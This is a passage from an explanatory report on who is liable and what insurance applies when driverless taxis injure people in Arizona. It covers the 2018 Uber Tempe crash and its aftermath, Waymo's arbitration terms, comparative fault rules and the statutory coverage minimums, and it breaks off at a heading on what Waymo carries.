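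Arizona hadn't asked Uber for a safety plan or any other document. The governor's March 2018 order didn't change that, because Uber's cars had someone inside. The NTSB recommended that the state require anyone testing automated cars to submit an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive safety drivers, and that a group of experts review it before the state grants a permit. The 2021 statute requires neither the application nor the expert review.

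The NTSB's investigation didn't settle who was liable. The agency doesn't assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its report as evidence in a civil suit for damages.

### The criminal case

The Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which would normally have handled the case, had previously worked with Uber and passed the file to neighboring Yavapai County. The county attorney there, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote on March 4, 2019, that there was "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. She gave no reasons in the letter, which she wrote eight months before the NTSB published its findings, although much of the evidence behind those findings already existed.

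Once Uber was out of the case, Maricopa County no longer had a conflict of interest and took the file back. Polk advised having an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would have seen, because the video probably didn't show the scene accurately.

A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in August 2020. The charge required a "gross deviation" from the care a reasonable person would take. Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, argued in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* that prosecutors had let the grand jury compare her with someone driving an ordinary car rather than someone whose job was to monitor an automated one. They also accused prosecutors of withholding evidence that she wasn't watching the show, and police of letting Uber influence the investigation. No trial tested these claims.

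The motion's strongest argument is about the right comparison. Long, uneventful trips make it harder to keep watching, and Uber had removed the second person who might have noticed. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in that position to respond instantly. But Herzberg was visible for several seconds, so Vasquez needed to be watching the road during that time rather than to respond instantly.

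Uber told its safety drivers, including Vasquez, to watch the road constantly and intervene without being asked. In practice that is a Level 2 driver's job, although the same article classifies the car as Level 3 and newspapers called it fully autonomous.

Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment on July 28, 2023, before the case reached a jury. The offense was an undesignated felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanor if she completed probation. Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", Newsday reported. Judge David Garbarino imposed three years of supervised probation, due to end in July 2026.

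### The claims for money

Ten days after the crash, a lawyer for Herzberg's family said that "the matter has been resolved", according to KCUR's *Uber Reaches Settlement With Family Of Arizona Woman Killed By Driverless Car* (2018). The terms are secret. The family apparently had not sued Uber by then, so the company avoided discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents. Kratter and Morrison argue that this was why Uber settled so fast. Their explanation is plausible, though a company might also settle quickly to limit bad publicity. Either way, the settlement meant that discovery added nothing to the public record.

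About a year after the crash, Herzberg's husband, Rolf Erich Ziemann, and her daughter, Christine Wood, sued Arizona and Tempe in the Superior Court in Phoenix. They had first offered to settle for $10 million from each government, but neither responded, according to Legal Reader (2019). They alleged that the state had let Uber test its cars without properly investigating whether they were safe, and that both the state and the city had allowed unsafe conditions on the road.

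The claim against Tempe concerned an X-shaped brick pattern in the median that looked like a footpath leading to the place where Herzberg crossed. Logan Elia, a Tempe lawyer not involved in the case, thought the claim weak. Digital Trends quotes Elia as saying that a city generally has no duty to warn people of obvious dangers. There were signs against crossing, but the two on the edge she left from faced the road. The city later made them double-sided so that people on the median could read them, and replaced the bricks with rocks. These changes suggest that the layout could have been better, but they don't prove that it caused her to cross there.

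The family also pursued a claim against the state. Before the crash, the governor's chief of staff had told Phoenix New Times that Arizona would probably not be liable if a self-driving car killed someone. The NTSB report criticizing the state's oversight came out while the family was pursuing its case, but the family couldn't present it to a jury.

The filing of the suit got much more news coverage than its outcome. The Associated Press account of Vasquez's plea, four years later, doesn't mention the suit. The court docket would show how it ended. A win for the family would have helped clarify the duties of governments, but not what a robotaxi company owes the people its cars hit.

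### Why the case settled little for driverless taxis

Prosecutors could charge Vasquez because she was in the driver's seat and her job was to watch the road. A driverless Waymo has no one in that seat, so if one killed a pedestrian in similar circumstances, prosecutors would have to consider charging the company or the people who designed, tested or approved the system. Polk's letter would be little help to them because it doesn't explain what was missing from the case against Uber.

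The private settlement also meant that no civil court ruled on whether Uber's software was defective, whether it had to perform as well as a careful human driver, or how much Herzberg's decision to cross should reduce what Uber owed. A person injured by a driverless taxi would have to argue those points under Arizona's general liability law, without a precedent from the best-known crash of this kind.

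Uber was also still testing its car. The NTSB expected a system in development to make mistakes, and judged Uber largely on whether it had enough safeguards for when it did. Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017. A company that sells driverless rides is telling the public that its cars no longer need a human to catch their errors, so it would have trouble using Uber's excuse that the technology was unfinished.

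Part of what went wrong in Tempe was a one-second pause to let a human take over, which would make no sense in a car without a human driver. But any automated driving system could misclassify a person with a bicycle. To show that it had, an injured person would need the kind of second-by-second data that Uber gave the NTSB. In a Phoenix robotaxi crash, the company would hold that data, and the police there have already had trouble getting video from Waymo.

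## Who is liable when a driverless taxi injures someone in Arizona?

The company that runs the car is the obvious defendant, and it usually owes damages only in proportion to its fault. No Arizona court has published a ruling on who is liable when a driverless taxi injures someone. The 2021 act specifies who gets the traffic ticket but leaves damages to general injury law, which courts developed for human drivers and makers of defective goods.

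### The gap in the statute

Section 28-9702 treats an engaged automated driving system as the driver only under traffic law. The Arizona Legislature also made whoever files the written statement subject to an "other applicable penalty," but that probably doesn't include damages, which compensate an injured person for a loss. Injury claims would therefore fall under the ordinary law of negligence and product liability.

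After an ordinary crash, the injured person can sue the driver and sometimes the driver's employer. Nobody can sue software, because it isn't a legal person, so someone injured by a driverless taxi needs legal grounds to hold a company responsible for what the car did. This is easier in Phoenix than it might be elsewhere because Waymo both develops the driving system and runs the service. If separate companies wrote the software, owned the cars and ran the app, each could blame the others.

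Waymo has given some informal assurances. In 2017 Eric Anderson, transportation director of the Maricopa Association of Governments, a regional planning body, asked the company who would be responsible for a crash. According to Phoenix New Times' *If a Self-Driving Car Crashes, Who's to Blame?*, Waymo told him it had insurance and would assume all liability, at least during testing. A Waymo representative would confirm only the insurance. More recently, Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* argued that Waymo has accepted liability in advance for how its cars operate. Neither source shows a promise that an injured person could enforce, and Waymo could still dispute that its car was at fault in a given case.

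### Five ways to reach a company

An injured person can use several of these routes in the same lawsuit.

| Route | What the injured person must prove | Main evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence of the operator | The company didn't take reasonable care in testing, deploying or monitoring its cars, and this caused the injury | Test results, reports of earlier incidents, decisions about where and when to drive | The company |
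| Breach of a traffic law | The car broke a safety law meant to prevent this kind of harm, and the breach caused the injury | Video, traffic signal records, witnesses, sensor data | The company, the city, bystanders |
| Negligence of an employee | A worker made a careless mistake on the job that helped cause the injury | Remote assistance logs, the images the worker saw, training records | The company or its contractor |
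| Duty to a passenger | The company didn't take reasonable care of someone it was carrying | Cabin video, support calls, the choice of stopping place | Mostly the company |
| Product liability | A defect made the product unreasonably dangerous and caused the injury | Software versions, design files, sensor calibration, possible safer designs | The company and its suppliers |

Ryan Cowan, a California lawyer who represents injured people, recommends building a negligence claim around what people at the company did. His examples in *Get way more money on your Waymo cases* (Cowan, 2026) include sending cars out in unsafe conditions, ignoring earlier incidents and supervising remote assistance badly. A company can be careless in these ways even if its software works as its engineers intended. Proving this takes internal records and usually an expert, so it is hardly worth the expense for a $10,000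 injury.

Proving that the taxi broke a traffic law is a simpler route, because Arizona courts treat a breach of a specific safety law as negligence in itself. The injured person doesn't have to show separately what a careful driver would have done. If the Waymo that ran a red light in Phoenix in 2024 had hit someone, section 28-9702 would have kept the company from arguing that no "driver" had run the light. It could have argued that the software, not the company, broke the law, but that defense is weak because the company put the software on the road and told the state that it could obey traffic laws. The injured person wouldn't have needed a police ticket, because a jury can decide whether the car ran the light.

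Employers are liable for their employees' carelessness on the job. If a remote assistant employed by Waymo misreads a blocked lane and suggests a path into oncoming traffic, Waymo is liable for the mistake. Waymo might argue that the worker didn't cause the crash because its system can reject such guidance, but that would only shift the blame to its own software. Waymo has a better defense if a contractor employs the worker, because companies aren't normally liable for their contractors' carelessness. The injured person would then have to show that Waymo controlled how the contractor's staff did the work.

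In 2012 the Arizona Supreme Court held, in *Nunez v. Professional Transit Management*, that a company that carries the public owes its passengers reasonable care under the circumstances. Many other states require such companies to use more than ordinary care. California requires "utmost care and diligence", and a San Francisco judge applied that standard to Uber in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Will Face Trial in California Rider Sexual Assault Cases* (2025).

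California's higher standard could matter in Phoenix because Waymo's terms of service apply California law to disputes about "access to and use of our Services". An injured Phoenix passenger could argue that this entitles them to the higher standard, but it isn't certain that the clause covers injury claims as well as contract claims.

### Suing over a defective product

Under strict product liability, the injured person must prove that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. The design can be defective, as when software can't handle a common kind of road work. A single car can also be defective even though the design is sound, perhaps because a technician calibrated a sensor badly. A product can also be defective because the company didn't warn people about a danger it knew of.

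Arizona courts use two tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. The first is whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The second is whether the design's dangers outweigh its benefits, taking into account whether a safer design was practical. Jurors may find the first test hard to apply to a driverless car, because few people have firm expectations about how it should handle a half-closed lane. Under the second test, lawyers would argue over what a different version of the software would have done, which only the company can easily simulate.

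Waymo could object that it sells the public only rides, not cars. Arizona's product liability statutes apply to manufacturers and to sellers, including businesses that lease products. Cowan advises lawyers to define the product as the driving system, the sensors and software, or their installation in the car, not as "the ride." His advice concerns California, but an Arizona lawyer would face the same problem. Jaguar, Zeekr, Magna and the makers of individual parts are more conventional defendants if the fault is in the car's hardware.

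Bay Area Bicycle Law's *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages* (2025) combines these claims. According to the complaint, a Waymo stopped in a no-stopping zone beside a San Francisco bike lane to let out four passengers. One of them opened a door into a cyclist's path. She hit it and was thrown against a second Waymo, which had moved into the bike lane to drop off passengers. She sued Waymo and Alphabet for negligence, for battery (an intentional wrong), and for a defective product, the "Safe Exit" feature that is supposed to warn passengers about approaching cyclists. These are her allegations, and the battery claim looks hard to prove. The negligence and product claims are much more ordinary, and someone injured the same way in Tempe could make both.

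Because Waymo holds most of the evidence, Cowan tells lawyers to send a letter immediately demanding that it keep the sensor data, video and remote assistance logs. He expects Waymo to argue that much of the material is proprietary, which a judge can handle by limiting who may see it. Once a case is in court, Arizona's civil procedure rules should help, because they require each side to disclose relevant documents without being asked.

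### A reasonable driver or a reasonable product?

Legal scholars disagree about which of these approaches should apply in most cases. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), law professor Ryan Abbott argued that when a machine takes over a person's job and does it more safely, courts should judge its actions by the standard of negligence. Law professor William Widen and automated vehicle safety engineer Philip Koopman reached a similar standard through different reasoning in *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023). They want the law to give a "computer driver" the same duty of care as a human driver and to hold the manufacturer responsible for meeting it.

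The best argument for this approach is that people shouldn't have fewer rights because the car that hit them had no driver. Someone injured by a human who runs a red light doesn't have to explain what the driver was thinking. If a robotaxi runs the same light, requiring the injured person to find the flaw in millions of lines of code would make their case far more expensive for no good reason. Abbott had a different concern, that strict liability could discourage companies from replacing human drivers with safer machines.

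Mark Geistfeld, another law professor, took the product approach in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). He pointed out that every car in a fleet runs the same software, so the fleet behaves like one driver, and its record is the best evidence of whether the design is reasonably safe. A change that prevents one crash may cause others. For example, if the software brakes earlier for every shadow, other drivers will rear-end the cars more often, and a jury that considers only one crash doesn't see those added collisions.

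Holding a driverless car to the standard of a careful human driver can also be too lenient. The radar on Uber's test car detected Elaine Herzberg when a human driver might not yet have seen her. A car whose sensors outperform human senses could drive at least as well as a careful person and still cause an injury that a better design would have prevented.

A crash in California shows how much the choice of standard can matter. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old who was crossing the street near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. According to the company's own peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

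On those figures Waymo did better than a careful driver, but the comparison seems to begin when the child came into view. The NTSB found that the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and that five vehicles were lined up in the opposite lane. The car was about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. However quickly it braked, a lawyer for the child could argue that a careful human would already have been driving more slowly past a line of cars that might hide children. Under the product standard, the lawyer would also ask whether Waymo could have programmed its cars to slow down there without unreasonable delay.

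An injured person in Arizona can plead both negligence and product liability, so no court has to choose between the theories at the start of a case. The parties are more likely to argue over the theories when the judge decides what evidence the jury may hear. Waymo will want to present its whole fleet's safety record, while the injured person will want the jury to concentrate on what happened at one intersection.

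### How a jury divides the damages

Under Arizona's pure comparative fault rule (section 12-2505 of its statutes), a jury reduces an injured person's damages in proportion to their share of the fault. Someone who is 90 percent to blame can still recover 10 percent of their damages. The main exceptions are for injured people who caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and for some who were drunk or drugged.

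Section 12-2506 makes each defendant's liability "several only", so a defendant normally pays only its own percentage of the damages. The jury can assign fault to people who aren't in the lawsuit, including a driver nobody has identified, if the defendant gives notice before trial. A company also has to cover the shares of its employees and agents.

Suppose a robotaxi stops in a bike lane to drop off a passenger. A cyclist swerves around it without looking, and a speeding driver hits her and flees. A jury values her losses at $1 million.

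| | Share of fault | Share of the damages | What she receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi company | 30% | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Driver who fled | 50% | $500,000 | Nothing, unless someone finds the driver |
| Cyclist | 20% | $200,000 | Nothing, because this is her own share |

She collects $300,000. In a state where the company had to cover the missing driver's share as well, she would collect $800,000.

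The result can change if the cyclist wins on strict product liability, because under section 12-2509 an injured person's ordinary carelessness isn't a defense to such a claim. If her 20 percent dropped out and the other two parties kept their relative shares, the company's share would rise to 37.5 percent, or $375,000. She would still receive nothing from the missing driver. The Arizona Supreme Court held in 2007, in a case about a leaking water filter, that several-only liability applies to defective products too. Each company in the supply chain therefore owes only its own share, which could be a problem for an injured person if most of the blame falls on a foreign supplier that is hard to sue.

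Focal News' *Nearly Half of Police-Reported Waymo Crashes in Metro Phoenix Were Hit-and-Runs* (2026) found that the other driver fled in 43 of 88 police-recorded crashes involving Waymos over four years. Experts suggested that confusion and sudden braking by the Waymos could be partly to blame, but Waymo disputes that its cars are more prone to hit-and-runs. If a Waymo's braking did contribute to a crash, Waymo would owe a share of the damages, but the injured person could still be unable to collect the share owed by the driver who fled.

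A federal jury in Florida assigned 67 percent of the fault for a 2019 death involving Tesla's Autopilot to the driver and 33 percent to Tesla, according to Changing Lanes. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $42.5 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which Tesla has to pay alone. The case is a weak guide to how a jury would treat a driverless taxi, because the Tesla had a driver who was supposed to watch the road and could share the fault.

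Dividing fault is harder when one person suffers two impacts. Kropka's *Cruise”ing for “Waymo” Lawsuits* describes the 2023 Cruise crash, in which a human driver hit a pedestrian first. The robotaxi then hit her, stopped, and pulled away again, dragging her for 20 feet. An Arizona jury could attribute the injuries from the dragging to the company if doctors could separate them from the rest. If they couldn't, the Arizona Supreme Court's ruling in *Piner v. Superior Court* (1998) would require the defendants, rather than the pedestrian, to show which of them caused which injuries. If the defendants couldn't do so, the jury would divide the whole loss by fault.

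The legislature can't cap damages for death or injury, because Article 2, section 31 of the Arizona Constitution forbids it and Article 18, section 6 has a similar rule. To protect robotaxi companies with a cap, lawmakers would have to ask voters to amend the constitution. An injured person may still collect less than the full amount, since Arizona courts have upheld several-only liability on the grounds that it divides responsibility for a loss without limiting its size.

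### The 2025 motorcycle death in Tempe

A motorcyclist died in Tempe early on September 14, 2025, after colliding with an empty Waymo near Arizona State University. The most detailed public account is Waymo's own report to federal regulators, available as Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11713*.

By that account, the car was in the rightmost lane at 1:21 a.m. with its right turn signal on, slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian crossing the driveway. The front of the motorcycle hit the Waymo's rear left corner, and the rider fell into the road. A passenger car in the next lane then ran over the rider and drove off. The form lists the Waymo's speed as 8 mph. A Waymo spokesperson said less than a second passed between the two impacts, according to Boing Boing, which quoted the local station Arizona's Family.

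If the report is right, Waymo has a strong defense. Drivers have to leave enough room to stop behind a car that is slowing for a turn, and yielding to a pedestrian is a good reason to slow. The fleeing driver would probably also carry a large share of the fault. If a jury assigned Waymo no fault, the rider's family would have to collect from that driver, whom police were still looking for in the days after the crash.

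The family's best chance against Waymo would be to show that the car slowed abruptly or signaled too late. Waymo would then owe only the share of damages that matches its percentage of fault. The rider's ordinary carelessness wouldn't reduce a product liability claim, but the family would first have to find a defect in how the car slowed down.

The report can't settle these questions because Waymo wrote it, and it doesn't give the car's speed in the seconds before impact or how long the signal had been on. Nobody was inside the car to give another account. The pedestrian may have seen the crash, but the car's recordings would be the best evidence, and Waymo has them.

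### The 2026 crash at 20th Street and Van Buren

The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* compiles four local television stations' accounts of a November 2026 crash in Phoenix. At about 11:15 a.m. on November 16, two Waymos were stopped at the intersection when an oncoming SUV hit one of them and pushed it into the other, in the next lane. The Waymo that the SUV hit also struck the vehicle behind it. The SUV's driver went to the hospital in extremely critical condition. A person from one of the Waymos had injuries that weren't life-threatening, and a third person also went to the hospital.

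Police said speed may have been a factor but had no estimate of how fast the SUV was going. If it was a factor, the SUV's driver is likely to bear all or nearly all of the fault. A Waymo waiting at a traffic light is obeying the law, and a careful human driver in its place could hardly have moved out of the way. It makes no difference that the first Waymo hit the second, because the SUV caused both collisions. If the SUV's brakes had failed, its manufacturer or mechanic might share the blame, but Waymo's position would be the same.

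The injured Waymo passenger could sue the SUV's driver. To recover from Waymo, the passenger would need a claim based on something other than bad driving, such as a faulty seat belt that made the injuries worse. Video from the cars' cameras would also be valuable here, and Waymo has a good reason to share it because it would probably show that its cars weren't moving. The passenger may have to wait for a share of the SUV insurer's payout, which would be split among several injured people.

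These two crashes may be fairly typical. Arizona's Family reviewed 71 police reports on Waymo crashes in the Phoenix area and found that officers blamed the Waymo in about nine of them, or 13 percent, Boing Boing reported. A police officer's opinion doesn't bind a jury. The reports leave out crashes that a Waymo may have caused without touching another car, and Arizona's Family found at least one such crash, in Chandler. Someone hurt in such a crash can still sue, though Waymo might be the only party with a record that its car was there.

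### Account holders, guests and bystanders

The Waymo passenger in the Van Buren crash might have to take a claim against the SUV's driver to court and a claim against Waymo to a private arbitrator. Waymo's terms of service (Waymo, 2023) require users to settle nearly all disputes through confidential, binding arbitration, with no jury and no class actions. Cowan found that the clause was still in the terms in March 2026.

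Under Waymo's 2023 terms, a single arbitrator hears the case in the county of the user's billing address. A user who starts a case pays at most $250 in filing fees to JAMS, a private arbitration company, and Waymo pays the rest of its charges. The arbitrator can award anything a court could and must allow reasonable discovery. Users can still go to small claims court. New users can also refuse arbitration by emailing Waymo within 30 days of first accepting the terms, but few are likely to do this before a crash, and by then the 30 days have usually passed.

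Waymo's obligations to an account holder, a guest and a bystander differ mostly in where each can bring a claim:

- **An account holder** clicked to accept the terms and probably has to arbitrate. Cowan, who would have every reason to argue otherwise, considers the clause enforceable.
- **A guest** rode along on somebody else's booking. Waymo's terms cover anyone who uses the service "as a guest in a ride requested by another user", but a guest may never have seen them. Cowan thinks the answer depends on facts such as whether the guest had a chance to read the terms, often rode as a guest, or was a minor.
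- **A bystander** with no Waymo account, such as a pedestrian or someone in another car, never agreed to anything and can go to court.

A bystander who has a Waymo account is a harder case. The clause covers all disputes "arising out of or relating to" Waymo's services, and Waymo could argue that this includes one of its taxis hitting a customer who was out walking. A judge might well find that people who sign up for taxi rides don't expect to agree to that. But hundreds of thousands of people in Phoenix may eventually have accounts, so the argument could affect many pedestrians.

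Waymo's argument that its terms bind guests is weakened by the fact that those terms are not meant to give rights to anyone outside the contract. The terms require the account holder to make sure that guests agree to them, and to compensate Waymo for some claims that guests bring. The account holder doesn't have to compensate Waymo for claims over injuries that its service causes, except to the extent that the account holder or a guest was negligent or broke the rules.

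Arbitration would not necessarily reduce what an injured rider receives. Waymo's terms limit most claims to the price of the ride, but that limit doesn't apply to injuries caused by Waymo's negligence or a defect in its service. If an account holder dies, the family may be able to avoid arbitration. In a 2014 nursing home case, the Arizona Court of Appeals held that an arbitration agreement signed by someone who later died didn't bind relatives suing for their own losses. Waymo could argue that this ruling doesn't apply because its terms specify California law.

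Arbitration harms everyone else more than it harms the passenger in the case, because an arbitrator's decision is confidential and creates no precedent. A passenger could win a large award over a software fault, and the next injured person might never hear about it.

### No Arizona ruling yet

There is no public record of an Arizona verdict or settlement over an injury caused by a driverless Waymo, though some claims have probably ended in private payments, given how many crashes the police have recorded. In the closest known Arizona lawsuit, a parking attendant at Arizona State University sued Starship Technologies in Maricopa County Superior Court in July 2026, alleging that one of its food delivery robots backed into her and knocked her down. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026) reports that the suit claims both negligence and strict product liability. A ruling could show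 how an Arizona judge applies product law to a machine that steers itself, but it wouldn't settle how the law applies to a driverless car in traffic.

Companies can also settle to keep a question out of court, as Uber did in 2018. Since a judge upheld the Florida verdict in February 2026, Tesla has settled a series of fatal crash cases before trial, Electrek reported. Waymo has the same incentive when its software appears to be at fault. The first Arizona ruling may therefore come from a case that Waymo expects to win, and injured people would learn less from it about cases in which Waymo's cars are at fault.

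Arizona generally gives people two years to sue over an injury or death. For the Tempe motorcyclist's family, that period ends in September 2027.

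## What insurance must a driverless taxi carry, and who pays a claim?

Arizona has no insurance minimum designed for driverless taxis, but its minimums for app-based ride services probably apply. If they do, a Waymo needs $1 million of coverage with a passenger aboard, but only $25,000 per injured person while it waits for a booking. The company owes whatever its insurance doesn't pay. Waymo probably carries much more than the minimum, but it hasn't published how much.

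### The minimums in Arizona law

Before its cars operate without a human driver, a company must acknowledge to the Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) that the cars meet the "insurance requirements of this title". This means Title 28, Arizona's transportation code, but section 28-9702 doesn't specify which of the title's insurance rules apply to a robotaxi.

The Arizona Legislature's *Motor vehicle liability policy requirements* (section 28-4009) sets the insurance limits for ordinary cars. Its *Transportation network services; financial responsibility requirements; survey* (section 28-4038) covers companies such as Uber. Section 28-4039, which FindLaw publishes in its amended form, covers taxis, livery vehicles and limousines.

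All three require liability insurance, which pays people for injuries or property damage the policyholder causes. The ride services also need uninsured-motorist cover during a trip. This pays people in the car when someone else without insurance causes the crash.

| Rule | When it applies | Minimum liability cover | Minimum uninsured-motorist cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 28-4009, ordinary vehicles | At all times | $25,000 for one injured person, $50,000 for everyone injured, $15,000 for property | None |
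| Section 28-4038, app-based services | Driver logged in, no ride accepted | $25,000, $50,000 and $20,000 | None |
| Section 28-4038, app-based services | Ride accepted, no passenger aboard yet | $250,000 per incident | $25,000 per person, $75,000 per incident |
| Section 28-4038, app-based services | Passenger aboard | $1 million per incident | $25,000 per person, $75,000 per incident |
| Section 28-4039, taxis and limousines | Driver available, no ride accepted | $25,000, $50,000 and $20,000 | None |
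| Section 28-4039, taxis and limousines | Ride accepted or under way | $250,000 per incident | $25,000 per person, $75,000 per incident |

If an Uber hits a pedestrian while carrying a passenger, the full $1 million is available for the pedestrian's injuries too. Once the passenger gets out, the minimum coverage falls to $25,000 for one injured person, unless the driver has already accepted another ride.

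For fleets of seven or more vehicles, Section 28-4009 also caps what the insurer must pay for one accident at the policy's limit, however many of the fleet's cars were in it. Someone injured by two Waymos at once couldn't add the cover on one car to the cover on the other. The section also bars an insurer from avoiding the required cover after a crash by canceling the policy or arguing that the company broke its terms.

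### Insurance rules that depend on a driver

The tiers in section 28-4038 depend on what a "transportation network company driver" is doing. The Arizona Legislature's *28-9551. Definitions* describes this driver as an "individual" who pays the company a fee for connections to passengers and operates a car that the individual owns, leases or has permission to use. Waymo's software isn't an individual and doesn't pay a fee. Under a literal reading, the tiers therefore never apply to a driverless taxi, and only the ordinary limits in section 28-4009 do.

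Section 28-9704, which Counsel Stack publishes as *On-demand autonomous vehicle networks*, applies the ride-service rules to robotaxis, except those meant only for human drivers. But it refers only to chapter 30, article 3 of Title 28. The insurance tiers are in chapter 9, so the section neither removes them for driverless cars nor adapts them.

A company could argue from this that section 28-9704 brings in only the chapter 30 rules. An injured person could reply that chapter 9 already applied to every transportation network company and that nothing in the 2021 act changed that.

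Arizona's definition of a transportation network company doesn't seem to exclude a company that owns its cars. It covers a company that "may but is not deemed to own, operate or control" a driver's car, wording probably meant to keep Uber from being treated as the owner of its drivers' cars. The Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2729* summary is stricter, describing a network company as one whose drivers use vehicles the company doesn't own, which would exclude a company with its own fleet. ADOT gave Waymo a network company permit in 2018, AZ Big Media reported, and the permit doesn't distinguish between human-driven and autonomous vehicles, according to FenderBender's *Waymo Moves Closer to Official Launch* (2018).

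If a court decided that Waymo isn't a network company, the taxi rule would be the obvious alternative. It fits a fleet somewhat better because the duty falls on the owner listed in ADOT's records (Arizona Legislature, *28-4032. Persons subject to financial responsibility requirements*). The owner can either meet the tiers in the table or choose a flat package of $250,000 in liability cover and $250,000 in uninsured-motorist cover (Arizona Legislature, *28-4033. Financial responsibility requirements*). The flat package doesn't depend on whether anyone has booked a ride, but it is optional.

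The closest thing to an official reading is a set of conference slides from ADOT's Motor Vehicle Division. *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment in Arizona* (Abruzzo, 2025) lists ride-hailing under the rules for transportation network companies and notes "increased insurance requirements". This suggests that ADOT expects robotaxis to meet the insurance tiers, but the slide isn't a legal opinion and gives no amounts. ADOT's *Insurance Requirements for TNC*, the page a company would consult, explains each tier by what the driver is doing and doesn't mention driverless cars.

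Smith (2026), a legislative analyst in Connecticut, read Arizona's law the other way. *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* lists only the ordinary limits of $25,000, $50,000 and $15,000 for Arizona's driverless cars. Smith was surveying every state and may not have considered the ride-service rules. No Arizona court has ruled on the question, and there seems to be no attorney general's opinion or scholarly article about it.

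ADOT's apparent reading is more convincing. Section 28-4038 lets either the driver or the company provide the insurance, so the company can meet the requirement when there is no driver. Section 28-9702 also treats the automated driving system as the driver when officials assess compliance with "traffic or motor vehicle laws", which arguably include an insurance requirement for cars. Under the literal reading, an Uber passenger would have $1 million of cover and a Waymo passenger $25,000, which lawmakers are unlikely to have wanted. Still, they rewrote the tiers in 2024, when Waymo was already operating across much of the Valley, and left every reference to a driver in place.

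### A $400,000 injury in four situations

Suppose a driverless taxi injures one person, a jury values the losses at $400,000 and finds the company entirely at fault, and the company has only the minimum insurance. Each cell below shows what the insurer pays, then what the company pays itself.

| Who is hurt | App-based tiers apply | Taxi tiers apply | Only the ordinary limits apply |
|---|---|---|---|
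| Rider in the car | $400,000 / $0 | $250,000 / $150,000 | $25,000 / $375,000 |
| Cyclist, hit by a car on its way to a pickup | $250,000 / $150,000 | $250,000 / $150,000 | $25,000 / $375,000 |
| Pedestrian, hit by a car awaiting a booking | $25,000 / $375,000 | $25,000 / $375,000 | $25,000 / $375,000 |
| Pedestrian, hit by a car returning to its depot | $25,000 / $375,000 | $25,000 / $375,000 | $25,000 / $375,000 |

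If a car returning to its depot has logged off the network, the ordinary limits apply instead of those in section 28-4038. If the company leaves it logged on so that it can accept a booking along the way, the waiting tier applies. The pedestrian's cover is $25,000 in both cases, and only the property limit differs.

Low insurance limits between rides make some sense for human drivers, because someone who logs off Uber and drives home is using the car privately, usually with a personal policy. A robotaxi is always on company business, even when it is waiting, charging or going in for cleaning. Hubbard estimates that Waymo drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. If Phoenix is similar, the $1 million minimum applies to little more than half of the driving there.

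A motorcyclist died in Tempe in September 2025 after colliding with an empty Waymo. If the app-based tiers apply, the minimum insurance for that car was $250,000 when it was on its way to a rider and $25,000 otherwise, regardless of how the car was driving or how badly the motorcyclist was hurt.

The insurance minimum matters much less when the company is rich. Waymo could easily pay $375,000. A start-up with a few leased cars might not have the money, and an injured person who won in court could have to wait for payment alongside its other creditors. Arizona's written statement doesn't require a company to show that it could pay.

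### What changed in 2024

House Bill 2729, the Arizona Legislature's *Insurance coverage requirements; transportation companies* (2024), raised the minimum liability coverage with a passenger aboard from $250,000 to $1 million. It also cut the minimum uninsured-motorist coverage from $250,000 per crash to $25,000 per injured person and $75,000 per crash. A company must use the ordinary injury limits in section 28-4009 instead if those are greater, but currently they aren't. The governor signed the bill on April 2, 2024, and ADOT gives its effective date as September 14.

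According to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2729/S.B. 1272*, amendments added the increase in liability cover and raised the new uninsured-motorist figure from $50,000 to $75,000 per incident. The bill therefore seems to have started as only a reduction in uninsured-motorist cover. Taxi companies got the same reduction without having to buy more liability insurance.

The 2024 change is a large improvement for passengers whose taxi is at fault, but it leaves passengers hurt by a hit-and-run driver worse off. Suppose a driver runs a red light on McDowell Road, hits a Waymo and flees, and the Waymo's rider suffers $400,000 in losses. If nobody finds the driver, the driver counts as uninsured. The $1 million in liability cover pays nothing, because Waymo did nothing wrong. The required uninsured-motorist cover would have paid the rider $250,000 before the change, but now pays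 $25,000.

If three other people in the car were hurt as badly, the four would share $75,000. If only the ordinary limits apply to robotaxis, Arizona doesn't require the company to carry uninsured-motorist coverage.

In Phoenix, the other driver fled in nearly half of the police-recorded Waymo crashes that Focal News counted, although many of these were probably minor. If a jury found Waymo partly at fault in a hit-and-run, perhaps because its car braked late, the liability cover would pay that share of the damages. If that share were 10 percent, the rider would get another $40,000.

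The rider's own auto policy may also cover them. Arizona insurers must offer customers uninsured-motorist cover in writing, up to the policy's liability limits, according to the law firm JSH's guide *Uninsured and Underinsured Motorist Coverage* (2025). That cover generally applies when customers ride in other vehicles. But customers can decline it, and riders without a car often have no auto policy.

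Insurers must also offer underinsured-motorist cover, which pays when the person at fault has some insurance but not enough. Section 28-4038 doesn't require ride companies to carry it. In the November 2026 crash at 20th Street and Van Buren, an SUV hit a stationary Waymo with a passenger inside. If the SUV had only the minimum insurance, its insurer would owe the passenger at most $25,000, and everyone injured at most $50,000 in total.

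### What Waymo and others carry

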